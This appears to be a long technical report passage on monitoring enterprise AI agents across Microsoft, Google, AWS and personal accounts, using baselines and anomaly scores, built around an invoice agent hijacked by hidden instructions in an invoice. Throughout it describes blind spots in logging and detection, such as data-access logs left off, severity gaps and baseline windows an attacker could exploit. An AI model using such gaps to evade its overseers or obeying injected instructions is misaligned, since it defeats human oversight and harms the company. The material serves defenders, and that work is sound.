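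The documents most likely differ because they cover different things. An agent instance is a deployed copy of an agent, with its own user ID, so administrators can treat it like an employee's account. The automatic policy covers agents according to the platform that hosts them. None of the documents makes this distinction explicit, and they leave unclear how it applies to an agent built in Copilot Studio that also has an instance in Agent 365.

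The policy names don't make clear which policy covers an agent. Microsoft's security guidance uses "Risky AI usage" for people and "Risky Agents" for agents, but the training material also uses "Risky AI usage" for agent instances. To be sure, an administrator should look for the agent both in the list of users that a policy covers and in Purview's separate section for agents.

| Kind of agent | Insider risk scoring |
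|---|---|
| Hosted on Copilot Studio or Foundry | Automatic, unless an administrator has deleted the policy |
| Instance in Agent 365 | An administrator adds it by hand |
| From another company, listed in Microsoft's inventory | No risk level in November 2025; current position not established |
| Channel Agent in Teams | Not supported, although auditing is |

The third row comes from *Announcing New Microsoft Purview Capabilities to Protect GenAI Agents* (Ranganathan, 2025), and the last from Microsoft's guide to the Channel Agent, which works inside Teams channels. An agent can therefore appear in Microsoft's inventory without anyone scoring what it does.

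In a later notice, Microsoft (2026) said that insider risk management for agents would require Microsoft 365 E7 or Agent 365. A company that had the automatic policy during the preview may therefore lose it without one of these subscriptions. Microsoft had delayed the worldwide release and planned to finish it by the end of July 2026.

### Gemini in Workspace and Gemini Enterprise

Companies mainly use Gemini as the Google Workspace assistant in Gmail, Docs and Drive, or as Gemini Enterprise, formerly called Agentspace. The two are easy to confuse when a security company claims to monitor Gemini.

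Exabeam's announcements show that an outside SIEM can take in records from Gemini Enterprise and Google's Model Armor filter. They don't specify which events Google gives an administrator directly, how soon those events arrive or how long Google keeps them. They also don't show that the integration covers the Gemini assistant in Workspace. If a clerk asks Gemini in Gmail to summarise an invoice containing malicious instructions, a company that has connected only Gemini Enterprise may have no record of it in its SIEM.

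A customer can test most of this in an afternoon. An administrator could have a Gemini agent read a test email, open a named file and try to open another file that it isn't allowed to see, then check whether all three events appear in the logs and how long each takes. If only the email appears, the company can't yet build a baseline from file access. The administrator would need to check the settings before concluding that an event is missing, because most Google Cloud services always log administrative changes but record who read which data only if the customer switches those logs on.

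The test should also show whether the Drive log names the agent or only the clerk whose permissions it used.

### Personal accounts

A clerk whose company hasn't approved an agent may use her own. She might paste an invoice into her personal ChatGPT account, or connect that account to her work mailbox. Her employer has no administrator key for the account and can't ask OpenAI for the account's logs, so it can only monitor this use through her computer, her browser and the company network.

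According to LevelBlue, Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's protection software for company computers, records which person and machine visited ChatGPT or Claude, when, at which addresses, and how much data was sent and received. It doesn't record the prompt or the answer, so it can't show whether a two-megabyte upload was a supplier's invoice or a holiday photo. LevelBlue's sample search looks only for the names ChatGPT, Claude and OpenAI, so a team that copies it unchanged will miss Gemini.

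Browser tools can sometimes see the text. Microsoft says that on Windows computers enrolled in Purview, a company can warn employees who try to paste credit card numbers into ChatGPT, or block them. It says Purview also has an insider risk indicator for prompts and responses in AI applications that Purview discovers through employees' browsing. Companies have to set these features up, and LevelBlue notes that the browser extension has limits.

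All of this works only on devices the company manages. If the clerk photographs the invoice with her own phone and uses mobile data, her employer sees nothing.

An agent is harder to follow than a chat, even on a managed laptop. Once the clerk has connected her personal account to her work mailbox, the agent's requests to the mailbox come from OpenAI's servers and don't pass through her computer. The laptop may show only a short visit to ChatGPT while the agent reads two years of supplier correspondence. The company's directory and mail system are better sources of evidence. The directory may record that she gave an outside app permission to read her mail, and the mail system may record that the app read it. Requiring an administrator to approve such connections would be more reliable than looking for them afterwards.

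#### What the providers watch for

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google can act against accounts that break their usage rules, but this doesn't replace monitoring by the employer, because providers and employers look for different things. A provider might be interested in someone who uses its model to write malware. An employee who pastes a supplier's bank details into a chat for a quick summary probably breaks her employer's rules, but to the provider it looks like ordinary office work. The provider also doesn't know what the invoice agent normally does or which bank account is the right one.

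Little is known about exactly what providers check on personal accounts. OpenAI says in its documentation for business customers that it logs some data internally for audit and security, and that customers can't delete this data through the compliance interface. It doesn't explain there what it looks for. An employer has no reason to expect a provider to warn it about an employee's personal account, and shouldn't count such warnings as part of its monitoring.

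### The records side by side

"Not established" in this table means that the point is unconfirmed, not that the feature is missing. A customer should ask the provider or run a test.

| | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Copilot Studio agents with Agent 365 | Gemini | Personal accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of conversations | Yes, with the workspace owner's permission | Yes, in Purview, with the right role | Not established | None from the provider; browser tools may capture some |
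| Agent and connector activity | Agent runs, connector calls, app requests and results | Agent runs, model calls and tool calls | Gemini Enterprise supplies records to Exabeam; full list of events not established | None from the provider; the company's own mail and directory logs may show access |
| Delay | Minutes, plus the time between the SIEM's requests | Minutes to hours in Defender; a day or more for Purview reports | Not established | Depends on the employer's tools |
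| Retention | 30 days | The company can set a period for prompts and responses; period for other records not established | Not established | Depends on the employer's tools |
| Licence | ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu | Agent 365, as an add-on or in Microsoft 365 E7 | Not established | No licence gives the employer access |
| Route to a SIEM | Log files that the SIEM downloads | Search in Defender, or an integration | Exabeam's integration for Gemini Enterprise; other routes not established | Logs from computers, browsers and the network |
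| Provider's own misuse monitoring | Internal security logs; what OpenAI looks for not established | Not established | Not established | Exact checks not established for any of the three |

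## Monitoring agents built on cloud platforms

A company that writes its own invoice agent and hosts it in the cloud has much more control over the records. Its developers can add the clerk's name and approval to the trace, and build separate tools for risky actions. Because the agent runs in the company's cloud account, often next to the databases it reads, analysts can compare its trace with the cloud's own logs.

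Audit logs record requests to cloud services and the account that made each one. Some entries cover administrative changes, such as a new permission, and others cover access to data. Network flow logs list connections, with addresses and byte counts but no content. The three largest clouds all record administrative changes automatically, but customers usually have to turn on logging of data access themselves. One reason is volume. AWS (Amazon Web Services) warns that a busy gateway can produce thousands of entries in a short time, and it charges for them.

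### Google Cloud

Google hosts custom agents on Agent Runtime, formerly Vertex AI Agent Engine, and Google's detector names still contain "Agent Engine". For tracing, Google Cloud recommends building agents with its Agent Development Kit, which produces spans in the OpenTelemetry format. Google's Application Monitoring service uses those spans to count model calls, tokens and errors. If an agent's framework uses different field names in its spans, the agent could run normally but be missing from these counts.

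BigQuery, Google's database for large-scale analysis, logs data access by default, but Cloud SQL, another Google database service, does not.

Google also offers threat detection for agents on Agent Runtime. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists more than 30 runtime detectors, which monitor the programs running in the agent's environment, and 14 control-plane detectors, which search logs. All are in preview.

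The runtime detectors look for signs of a break-in, such as a program that searches for passwords, mines cryptocurrency or gives an outsider remote control. They also use a machine learning model to evaluate Bash and Python scripts, which is useful when agents write and run their own code. Customers have to enable Google's Container Threat Detection API on every project that contains agents to use these detectors, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Platform Threat Detection*.

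The process that collects this information can take up to a minute to start. A newly started invoice agent that takes about 13 seconds per run could handle four invoices before monitoring begins. Google also discards whatever it judges harmless, so an investigator can't use this service later to see which commands the agent ran.

The control-plane detectors are on by default. Several look for an agent exploring beyond its job, for example by checking its own permissions or repeatedly attempting changes it isn't allowed to make. Others look for data leaving the company, such as an agent exporting a database to an outside storage bucket. But the Cloud SQL detectors rely on data access logs, which may be turned off even when the detectors are on.

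Google rates copying a BigQuery table outside the organisation as high severity, but extracting BigQuery data to an outside bucket as low. A team that reviews only high-severity findings would miss the extraction.

Google Cloud also has detections for AI services in general, including ones for dormant accounts that become active and requests from new locations. These are closer to behaviour analytics, although they concern the account more than the agent's task.

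None of these detectors is likely to catch the hijacked invoice run, because the agent starts no malicious program, asks for no new permission and copies no data out of the company. The customer has to supply a rule that flags a change of bank details just before a payment.

### Amazon Web Services

AWS groups its services for agents under the name Bedrock AgentCore. They include a runtime that hosts agents, a gateway that connects them to tools, and services for identity, memory and policy. AgentCore became generally available in October 2025, according to S&P Global (2026).

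By default, AgentCore supplies only metrics for an agent, as AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* shows, although AWS also sets up a place to store the runtime's logs. To get a full trace, a company has to follow several steps from AWS's *Add observability to your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resources*:

1. Turn on Transaction Search, a one-time setting in CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service.
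2. Turn on tracing separately for the agent and for each gateway and memory store it uses.
3. Add AWS's version of the OpenTelemetry software to the agent's code, and check that the agent's framework produces traces.
4. Choose where to send the gateway and memory logs, because AWS doesn't pick a destination.

If the team forgets to monitor the gateway, the agent's own spans can still show that it called a tool, but not how the gateway handled the call. AWS's built-in tools, which include a browser and a code interpreter, produce no logs unless the developer adds logging, so the steps inside a script can stay hidden.

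AWS normally puts trace spans from different agents in one shared log group, so someone debugging a marketing agent might be able to read an invoice agent's spans. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, describes a setting that sends each agent's spans to a separate log group.

AgentCore's policy service decides which actions an agent may take, and it produces its own metrics and spans. In June 2026, AWS added content checks on the inputs and outputs of the agent's tools (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). These checks run inline, unlike the log analysis that AWS sells separately.

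#### CloudTrail

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records management events by default but not data events. Calls through an AgentCore gateway are data events. To record the invoice agent's gateway calls, the company has to create a "trail" (a setting that saves events to storage) and select that event type.

Whether CloudTrail logs an agent's model calls by default depends on the endpoint the agent uses. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* explains that calls to the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint count as management events, while calls to `bedrock-mantle` count as data events. If a developer moves the agent from the first endpoint to the second, the agent will work as before, but its model calls will no longer appear in the audit log unless someone also enables data events.

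AWS warns that CloudTrail files don't list events in any particular order. An analyst has to sort the events by time, or match them to spans by an identifier, before reading them as a sequence.

#### GuardDuty

GuardDuty AI Protection comes closest to behaviour analytics among the detections AWS supplies. It became generally available in July 2026, according to Constellation Research's *AWS fleshes out Security Hub with AI workload protection, Microsoft Azure support*. Customers have to enable it, but they don't need a CloudTrail trail, because GuardDuty collects the events separately. Only GuardDuty receives the events collected this way, so a company that wants to write its own rules about them still needs a trail.

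AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* describes three kinds of alert, all rated low severity by default:

- An anomalous model invocation departs from the account's baseline, which covers the model, the type of request, the network address and the software making the request.
- Cost harvesting means that someone is running up the bill with unusually large inputs or outputs. GuardDuty raises this alert only if other signals are unusual too.
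- Direct prompt injection means that a Bedrock guardrail, AWS's content filter, has detected an attack in a prompt with high confidence. The customer has to set up the guardrail first.

The first alert has a good chance of catching someone who uses the agent's stolen credentials from another network. It is much less useful against the white text in the invoice, because the hijacked agent still calls the same model from the same address with the same software. Its token counts also barely change. GuardDuty collects events from AgentCore, but none of the three alerts covers which tools an agent called or how many records it read.

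GuardDuty's basic plan helps protect the monitoring itself. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection* says the plan can flag the unusual removal of a guardrail or someone disabling the log of model calls.

Since September 2026, customers have also been able to choose from a set of Custom Detection Rules, which AWS supplies despite the name. According to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty adds optional threat detection rules* (2026), they cover events such as signing in without a second factor, which is suspicious in some accounts and routine in others. Customers can test a rule in a dry run before it goes live. They still have to write their own rules about supplier records or payments.

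ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* reports that at its re:Invent conference in December 2026, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity. This should make logs easier to read when one agent hands work to another, if the sub-agent signs in with its own identity.

### Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry, formerly Azure AI Foundry, can trace an agent's tool calls and decisions, but Microsoft still labels the feature a preview. To view the data, customers create a resource in Application Insights, Azure's monitoring service. To search for misuse, Microsoft recommends bringing those traces into its SIEM, Sentinel, along with Purview logs. Azure's activity log records administrative changes automatically, but customers must create a diagnostic setting for each resource to record most data access.

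Microsoft first offered security alerts for Foundry agents as a public preview in Defender for Cloud. The alerts moved to Agent 365 on 1 July 2026, and customers without an Agent 365 licence lost them. *AI Features Cut from Defender for Cloud to Enhance Agent 365* (Miller, 2026) confirms the change and notes that it raises costs.

Microsoft says that Defender for AI Services still protects the models in Foundry, such as those from Azure OpenAI, but no longer raises alerts about agents. Another Defender plan still finds Foundry accounts and projects, but not the agents inside them. A company that hasn't bought Agent 365 may therefore see AI alerts and Foundry projects in its console and wrongly assume that its agents are being monitored.

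Even companies with a licence need to edit their saved searches, because Microsoft is replacing `AIAgentInfo`, the table that lists agents, with one named `AgentInfo`. Agent 365 rules that blocked actions stopped doing so on 1 July, and administrators had to redefine them on a new settings page.

A company with the licence gets replacement alerts that run on Agent 365's own activity logs. Microsoft offers "near-real-time" detection alerts for Foundry agents, but it lists extended real-time protection only for agents built in Copilot Studio. Alerts for a Foundry agent may therefore arrive after a payment has gone out.

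### A permitted query that returned 48,210 invoices

Suppose the invoice agent runs on Google Cloud and the company keeps its invoices in BigQuery. The clerk asks the agent to check one invoice. That requires one purchase order and the supplier's recent payments, perhaps a dozen rows. The two records below are illustrative:

```
Agent trace
  invoke_agent invoice-agent         user: accounts payable clerk
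  execute_tool query_invoices        0.9 s, no error
                                     BigQuery job: job-5521

BigQuery data access log
  job-5521                           account: invoice-agent
                                     table: invoices
                                     rows returned: 48,210
```

The trace looks normal. The agent is allowed to use `query_invoices`, calls it at the usual point and gets no error. The token count looks normal too, because the tool saves the full result to a temporary file and passes only the first twenty rows to the model.

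The BigQuery log looks unremarkable too, because the agent's account is allowed to read the table and a month-end report might well return 48,000 rows. An analyst can spot the problem only by seeing that the query belonged to a run about one invoice.

To join the records, the developer can have the tool save BigQuery's job ID on the span, as in the example, or attach the trace ID to the query as a label, which BigQuery copies into its log. Matching the records by time would fail for an agent that handles ten invoices at once.

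Once both records are searchable in one place, a rule can add up the rows returned in each run and divide by the number of invoices the run handled. If the usual figure is between 5 and 40, 48,210 is an obvious outlier. The company has to write this rule itself, because Google's BigQuery detectors flag data leaving the organisation or attempts to cross a protected boundary, and here the data has stayed inside.

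BigQuery logs how much data each query processes, but a rule based on that figure could fail to distinguish a search for one purchase order from a search for all of them. In a table without partitions or clustering, both searches can scan the same amount of data.

The alert doesn't show what caused the behaviour. The logged query might lack a filter, which could be due to a programming mistake or an instruction hidden in the invoice. If the company stores the tool's arguments and the email, the analyst can check whether the model left the filter out and whether the email contained an instruction to do so.

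Network flow logs may then help show whether the file was sent elsewhere, for example if they record a large transfer to an unfamiliar address a few seconds later. This works only if the agent's traffic passes through a network that the company logs, but managed runtimes can send traffic through the provider's network instead.

The database's log gives a row count that is independent of the tool's suspect code, and it also covers queries that bypass the tool. Having the tool write the count on its own span would be simpler, and a developer should probably do that as well.

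The same join is harder with some other kinds of storage. If the invoices were PDF files in S3, AWS's file storage service, CloudTrail would record each file the agent opened only if the company had enabled data events. If they were in a PostgreSQL database on AWS, the company would need the database's audit log, because individual queries don't go through AWS's own interfaces and CloudTrail would not record them.

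### An agent on Google Cloud that uses a tool on AWS

Suppose the agent stays on Google Cloud but the accounting system is on AWS, and the agent reaches it through an AgentCore gateway. Each cloud records only part of the run, so an investigator needs something that appears in both records to link them.

| Identifier | Does it survive the crossing? |
|---|---|
| Trace ID | Yes, if the agent sends it in a standard header named `traceparent` and the software on AWS uses it |
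| Session ID | Only if the developer copies it into the request |
| Clerk's name | Only if the developer adds it, for example in a header named `baggage`, or if the sign-in token includes it |
| Agent's Google account | Not as an AWS account; a sign-in token may name it |
| Google's job and request IDs | No, unless the developer copies them |

The trace ID is the best of these because it identifies a single run. AWS lists `traceparent` among the headers that a caller can send to agents and built-in tools in AgentCore, but that list doesn't cover gateways. A developer should make one test call and check that the same trace ID appears on both sides.

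Even when the ID is preserved, Google may hold the spans from the first half of the run and AWS those from the second. AWS accepts traces from agents hosted elsewhere, so the company could collect everything in CloudWatch. However, the documented setup puts an AWS access key in the agent's environment, where anyone who breaks into the agent could steal it. Alternatively, the company could send both sets of spans to its SIEM.

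Sampling can also leave the company with only half the trace of a run that spans two clouds. If each cloud independently keeps a random tenth of its traces, the company will have both halves of only one run in a hundred. The `traceparent` header can carry the first system's decision to keep a trace, but this helps only if the second system follows it.

The clerk's name may be wrong, because the caller writes the `baggage` header as plain text and a compromised agent could put anyone's name there. The name may also be missing from some logs, because AWS lists this header for calls to an agent but not for calls to built-in tools or the identity service.

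A sign-in token is better evidence because its issuer signs it. AgentCore gateways can accept a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed statement of who the caller is, instead of AWS's usual signature. AWS notes that CloudTrail therefore stores identity differently for gateway calls than for ordinary data events. A detection rule written for ordinary data events could miss it. The token may name the clerk, the agent or both, depending on how the company issued it.

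Monitoring can lose track of an agent again after its request passes through the gateway. If the gateway connects to the accounting database using its own AWS account, the database logs every request under the gateway's identity. Ten agents from three clouds could appear as one user, unless the gateway's records include an identifier that the database also logs. If the accounting system belongs to another company, its logs may not be available at all.

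An agent that uses AWS's own MCP server leaves a clearer record, because AWS logs calls to that server in CloudTrail. Those logs still don't show what the agent was doing on Google Cloud when it made the call.

The supplied detections also don't extend across clouds. GuardDuty AI Protection baselines model calls on AWS, but this agent's model runs on Google Cloud. Google's detectors can monitor the agent's environment, but its database detectors cover BigQuery and Cloud SQL, not a database on AWS. Both services could be working while neither covers the step in which the agent changes a supplier's bank details.

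#### Lists of agents across clouds

Some products can at least find agents in more than one cloud. Microsoft's registry sync, a preview feature, replaces the connectors that Defender for Cloud previously used to discover agents in other companies' clouds. AWS has announced Continuum for agents, which lists a company's agents and identifies unapproved ones. Infobae's *Amazon amplía su alianza con OpenAI y anuncia nuevas herramientas de seguridad* (2026) reports that it is in preview, and Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* says that AWS also intends Continuum to find agents in Azure and Google Cloud.

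An inventory like this would help a company discover the invoice agent, but it wouldn't connect a span on Google Cloud to a database entry on AWS. AWS's Security Hub also covers Azure, but AWS describes that coverage as checks for misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, not a record of agent runs.

In Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I* (2026), Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout doesn't think the industry has fully solved governing agents across clouds. She advises customers to consider independent checks when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent runtime and the security controls. The test call across the gateway is a small check of this kind, and a company can repeat it whenever either side changes.

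### The three platforms compared

"Not established" again means that the point is unconfirmed.

| | Google Cloud | AWS | Microsoft Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded by default | Administrative changes; BigQuery data access; default for agent traces not established | Agent metrics and runtime logs; management events, including some model calls | Administrative changes; Agent 365 activity logs once the company has a licence |
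| Customer must switch on | Most other data access logs; the API for runtime detectors | Transaction Search, tracing for each resource, OpenTelemetry software in the agent, data events, GuardDuty AI Protection | Application Insights, diagnostic settings, Agent 365 |
| Detections supplied | Malicious programs, exploration of permissions, data leaving the company | Unusual model calls, cost harvesting, direct prompt injection | Near-real-time alerts about agents; separate alerts about models |
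| Detections the customer must write | Rows read per invoice; bank details changed before a payment | The same, plus unusual sequences of tool calls | Rules for the company's own tools and data |
| Status | Threat detection for agents in preview; status of tracing not established | AgentCore and GuardDuty AI Protection generally available; Continuum for agents in preview | Tracing in preview; Agent 365 generally available; status of individual alerts not established |
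| Agents on other clouds | Not established | Can send traces to CloudWatch; AWS plans to find them through Continuum | Registry sync, in preview |

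## Learning an agent's normal behaviour and scoring departures from it

To flag an invoice agent that reads far more rows than usual, an analyst first needs a baseline, which summarises the agent's usual activity. She builds it by choosing a feature to measure, such as database reads per day, and summarising that feature over a window of past activity. She then compares new activity with the baseline to get an anomaly score, which measures how far the new activity lies from the baseline. The figures for the invoice agent below are illustrative.

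### Counting database reads

For volume, a common anomaly score is the z-score:

```
z = (x - mean) / standard deviation
```

Here x is today's count, and the standard deviation measures how much the count usually varies from day to day. Suppose that over the last 30 working days the agent averaged 240 database reads a day, with a standard deviation of 20. Today it makes 330. The score is (330 - 240) / 20 = 4.5, well above 3, a common threshold for a closer look.

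A score this high is a reason for the analyst to look at the agent, but it isn't the probability of an attack. It would occur by chance about once in 800 years if daily reads followed a bell curve, but real workloads don't. Suppliers send more invoices at the end of the month, and the agent might reach 330 reads every time.

Measuring reads per invoice would remove some of these false alarms. An agent that normally makes 240 reads to handle 60 invoices makes four reads per invoice, so about 330 reads would be ordinary on a day with 82 invoices. If it made 330 reads on a day with only 60 invoices, the invoices wouldn't explain 90 of them.

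A 30-day window adapts quickly when the work changes, but it includes only one or two month-ends. A longer window would let the analyst compare each month-end with earlier ones, but only if the company has kept the logs.

Some features that work well for monitoring employees are of little use for agents. In TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, Findlay Whitelaw of Exabeam notes that activity at 3 am may be a warning sign for a person but not for an agent, which can legitimately work all night. An agent may also contact dozens of services within seconds in a single job. She concludes that analysts should ask what is unusual for each agent.

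### Scoring the order of steps

An agent can make its usual number of tool calls and still do something strange. To catch this, an analyst can score the order of the calls:

```
score = average of -ln P(action given previous action)
```

P is the proportion of past times the agent took the previous action and then went straight on to this one, and ln is the natural logarithm. The less often this action has followed the previous one, the more it adds to the score, starting from almost nothing for an action that nearly always follows.

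| Step | P | -ln P |
|---|---|---|
| `find_supplier` after `read_mailbox` | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| `query_invoices` after `find_supplier` | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| `draft_payment` after `query_invoices` | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Average for the normal run | | 0.16 |
| HR database read after `query_invoices`, in place of the payment | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Average for the run with the HR read | | 2.41 |

If the agent has never read the HR database, the probability estimated from past runs is zero and the score is infinite. The usual fix is to add one to the count of every possible action. Suppose the agent has eight tools and the logs contain 992 calls straight after `query_invoices`, none to the HR database. The estimate is then (0 + 1) / (992 + 8) = 0.001. If the logs contain only 12 such calls, the estimate is 1/20, and the score for the run falls from 2.41 to 1.11. The same action scores lower in a new agent because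 there is less evidence that it is unusual.

Averaging also hides a rare step in a long run. If the HR read were one of 30 steps and the rest were as ordinary as those in the table, the average would be only 0.39, so a detection rule should also check the least likely step.

This formula uses only the preceding tool call as context and ignores the arguments. If the invoice agent regularly corrects suppliers' phone numbers, the hijacked run that changes a bank account produces the same familiar pair, `find_supplier` followed by `update_supplier`. Some research systems, such as *TraceAegis* (2025), look for anomalies in an agent's history of actions and tool responses rather than in single pairs.

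### First-time events

Some rules flag anything an account does for the first time, so they need no average. Oort's *Microsoft Entra ID Admin Activity Anomaly* describes one for administrators' accounts. It raises an alert when an account performs a type of action it hasn't performed before, or when it changes ten or more targets within ten minutes, measured against a 90-day baseline. Customers can exclude certain activities or adjust the thresholds if busy administrators cause too many alerts.

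For the invoice agent, the most useful first-time event is probably a payment to an account number the company has never paid before. Flagging these payments would catch the hijacked run even if the agent called its tools in the usual order. It would also flag payments to every new supplier and every supplier that had legitimately changed banks, so someone would need to check them. The rule works only if the company records each account number or a coded fingerprint of it.

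### Learning from similar agents

On its first day, everything an agent does is a first-time event. A company with several invoice agents can compare the new one with the others, just as older tools compared a bookkeeper with her colleagues. One way is to give the group's average more weight while the agent has little history:

```
expected = n/(n + k) × agent's own mean + k/(n + k) × group mean
```

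Here n is the number of days of history, and k is the number of days after which the agent's own record counts as much as the group's. Suppose a new agent in a smaller office averages 180 reads a day over its first 5 days, while similar agents average 240. With k set to 20, the expected figure is 0.2 × 180 + 0.8 × 240 = 228. If the agent's average stays the same, the expected figure falls to 195 after 60 days. In the first week, an attacker could add nearly 50 reads a day without exceeding the expected figure.

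An agent can also differ from its group for harmless reasons. An invoice agent in an office with many foreign suppliers, for example, might look up exchange rates that the other agents never need. *ProvAgent* (2026) describes a threat-detection system in which a language model compares a suspicious item with its most similar known item and with harmless items of the same type. The model is instructed to treat a mismatch as an anomaly only if the unusual behaviour itself looks suspicious.

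Peer comparison is weakest when the agents are copies. If a developer builds ten invoice agents from a template that includes a nightly read of the payroll database, all ten will perform that read, so none will stand out from the others.

### Microsoft Entra's six detections

Microsoft Entra ID Protection shows how a vendor applies some of these methods. In its documentation of May 2026, Microsoft lists six detections for agents:

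| Detection | What it compares or records | Uses the agent's usual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The resources an agent targets, against those it usually accesses | Yes |
| Sign-in spike | The number of sign-ins, against the agent's usual frequency | Yes |
| Failed access attempt | A failed attempt to reach a resource, against the agent's permissions | No |
| Sign-in by risky user | The person behind a delegated sign-in, against the users already marked as risky | No |
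| Confirmed compromised | An administrator's decision that the agent is compromised | No |
| Microsoft Entra threat intelligence | The agent's activity, against known attack patterns | No |

Only the first two detections clearly compare an agent with its own baseline, and they rely mainly on its sign-ins and the resources it requests. The HR database read could trigger the first if the agent reaches the database through Entra as a separate resource. The 330 database reads probably wouldn't trigger the second, because an agent can make many reads after one sign-in. Neither detection is likely to flag the hijacked run, because the agent signs in to the usual accounting system the usual number of times.

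In May 2026, all six detections were offline. Microsoft says offline detections in ID Protection can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, so a company might learn on Wednesday about something the agent did on Monday.

Microsoft revised its documentation on 17 June, according to *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a daily log of edits to those pages. It removed the "Preview" label from the feature and added an explanation of how the software handles new agents. It is unclear whether all six detections are still offline, so customers should check the detection types in the current documentation. Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) says that customers will need a licence for Agent 365 or Microsoft 365 E7 to keep using the feature.

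#### When the clerk gets the risk score

According to the June revision, when the invoice agent uses delegated access to work with the clerk's permissions, Entra attributes risky activity to her. Microsoft says this lets a company deal with the compromised user session without interrupting the agent for everyone else.

This makes sense if a thief has stolen the clerk's password, but less sense if the agent has obeyed an instruction in an invoice, because the agent would read the same invoice again after she reset her password. An analyst who sees a risk alert for someone in accounts payable should therefore check whether an agent was working for that person at the time.

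#### What an administrator's answer does to later alerts

Entra gives administrators two ways to close a harmless alert. "Confirm safe" marks it as a false positive and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. "Dismiss risk" clears the alert, but the system can still flag similar activity. If the invoice agent reads the HR database once for an approved audit, "Dismiss risk" is the safer choice, because "Confirm safe" could keep the system from flagging a later read that nobody approved.

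### Exabeam's features and the missing error rates

Exabeam's profiles cover more of an agent's daily work, tracking requests, tokens, tool calls, web sessions and outbound activity. According to the April 2026 release, the software flags events such as sudden spikes in API calls or token consumption. It also looks for first-time role assignments, unusual permission changes, and the first time someone creates or runs an agent.

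If Exabeam receives a record of every database read, logged as a tool call, it has a better chance than Entra of detecting the jump from 240 to 330. Its ability to detect the hijacked run would depend on whether it profiles individual tools and their order or only the total number of calls, which the release doesn't specify. The release also omits the window length, formula and threshold, so a customer can't calculate in advance what would cause an alert.

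Like Exabeam's release, Microsoft's documentation of its detections gives no error rates. Microsoft's deployment guidance says blocking risky agents has a low impact because "legitimate agents are unaffected", but offers no measurement to support this. The June documentation describes a feature meant to prevent false positives in new agents, which suggests that Microsoft expects legitimate agents to sometimes look suspicious.

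A customer can at least measure false alarms by running the detections for a month without blocking anything and counting the alerts that turn out to be harmless. Whether that number is manageable depends on how rare real attacks are and how many agent runs the company has.

### Whether agents have a stable normal

All of these methods assume that an agent behaves today much as it did last month. There is reason to expect this of a narrow agent, which has one job and a fixed set of tools, and whose behaviour doesn't vary with mood or fatigue. *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, a security architecture paper, describes agents as more predictable than people in some respects and suggests using an agent's usual behaviour to authenticate it continuously, much as a person can be recognised by the way they type.

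Tests of language models give mixed support for learning an agent's normal behaviour. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models repeatedly on identical inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent, averaging 2.3 different sequences of actions per task. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2, though newer models may differ. An analyst could build a baseline from two or three common sequences per task, but treating every departure from a single sequence as an anomaly would cause many false alarms.

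How consistent an agent appears depends on how its runs are compared. *GraphACM* (2026) points out that exact-match methods count two runs as different even if one contains a single extra action. It proposes merging equivalent situations from different runs into a graph and comparing what the agent did in each situation. For example, an invoice agent might find at step three of one run and step six of another that a purchase order number is missing. If it emails the supplier both times, it has behaved consistently, although comparing the third step of each run would show a difference.

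*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) treats the sequence of tool names and the arguments passed to those tools as separate layers of behaviour. It hypothesises, probably correctly, that the sequence is much more consistent than the arguments. A baseline built on the sequence would therefore be steadier, but it would miss an attack that changes only an account number.

A change in an agent's environment can also change its behaviour. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents several tools that could do the same job and, without telling them, changed which tools were reliable partway through a session. Some models settled into a fixed routine within a few turns, while others kept varying. Frontier models continued to call the reliable tools alongside the others. So if the company's supplier database became unreliable, an invoice agent might start making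 extra calls even though nobody had attacked it or changed its code.

Even a stable agent can be doing the wrong thing. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, agents were right on 82–87% of the tasks they handled consistently and 41–65% of those they handled inconsistently. Differences in task difficulty explain part of this gap. When a model handled a hard task consistently, it was wrong in 52 of 61 cases, so a baseline built on those runs would mostly record wrong behaviour as normal.

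### General assistants and a baseline for each task

A general assistant's normal behaviour varies much more than an invoice agent's. Suppose an assistant summarises email on half its days, making about 40 database reads a day, and prepares financial reports on the other half, making about 440. Its mean is 240, the same as the invoice agent's, but its standard deviation is about 200. A day with 330 reads now scores (330 - 240) / 200 = 0.45, which looks ordinary even though the assistant has never had a day like it.

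One solution is to build a baseline for each task. If the agent averages 40 reads on email days, with a standard deviation of 10, 330 reads on an email day scores 29. This works well when the company can tell which task the agent is doing and has some history for each task. It doesn't help much with a request that nobody has made before.

The software should assign the task label from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside content. If it instead infers the task from the agent's actions, an attack can change which baseline the run is compared with. It could label the hijacked invoice run "updating a supplier's details", for example, a task in which changing a bank account is normal.

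### When the model changes overnight

A developer may give the invoice agent a new model that checks each purchase order more carefully, raising its average from 240 reads a day to 300. An ordinary day now scores (300 - 240) / 20 = 3 against the old baseline. The security team could get an alert every day until the window fills with new activity. Halfway through, the window contains equal numbers of old and new days and its standard deviation is about 36, so for a few weeks the baseline allows for nearly twice as much variation as either version of the agent has.

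Companies can avoid mixing the versions by starting a new baseline at each release. The version number in the trace, or the platform's log of changes to the agent, can trigger the reset. But each reset leaves the agent with no history, so if a baseline needs 30 days and the developer releases a new version every month, the agent will always be in its learning period.

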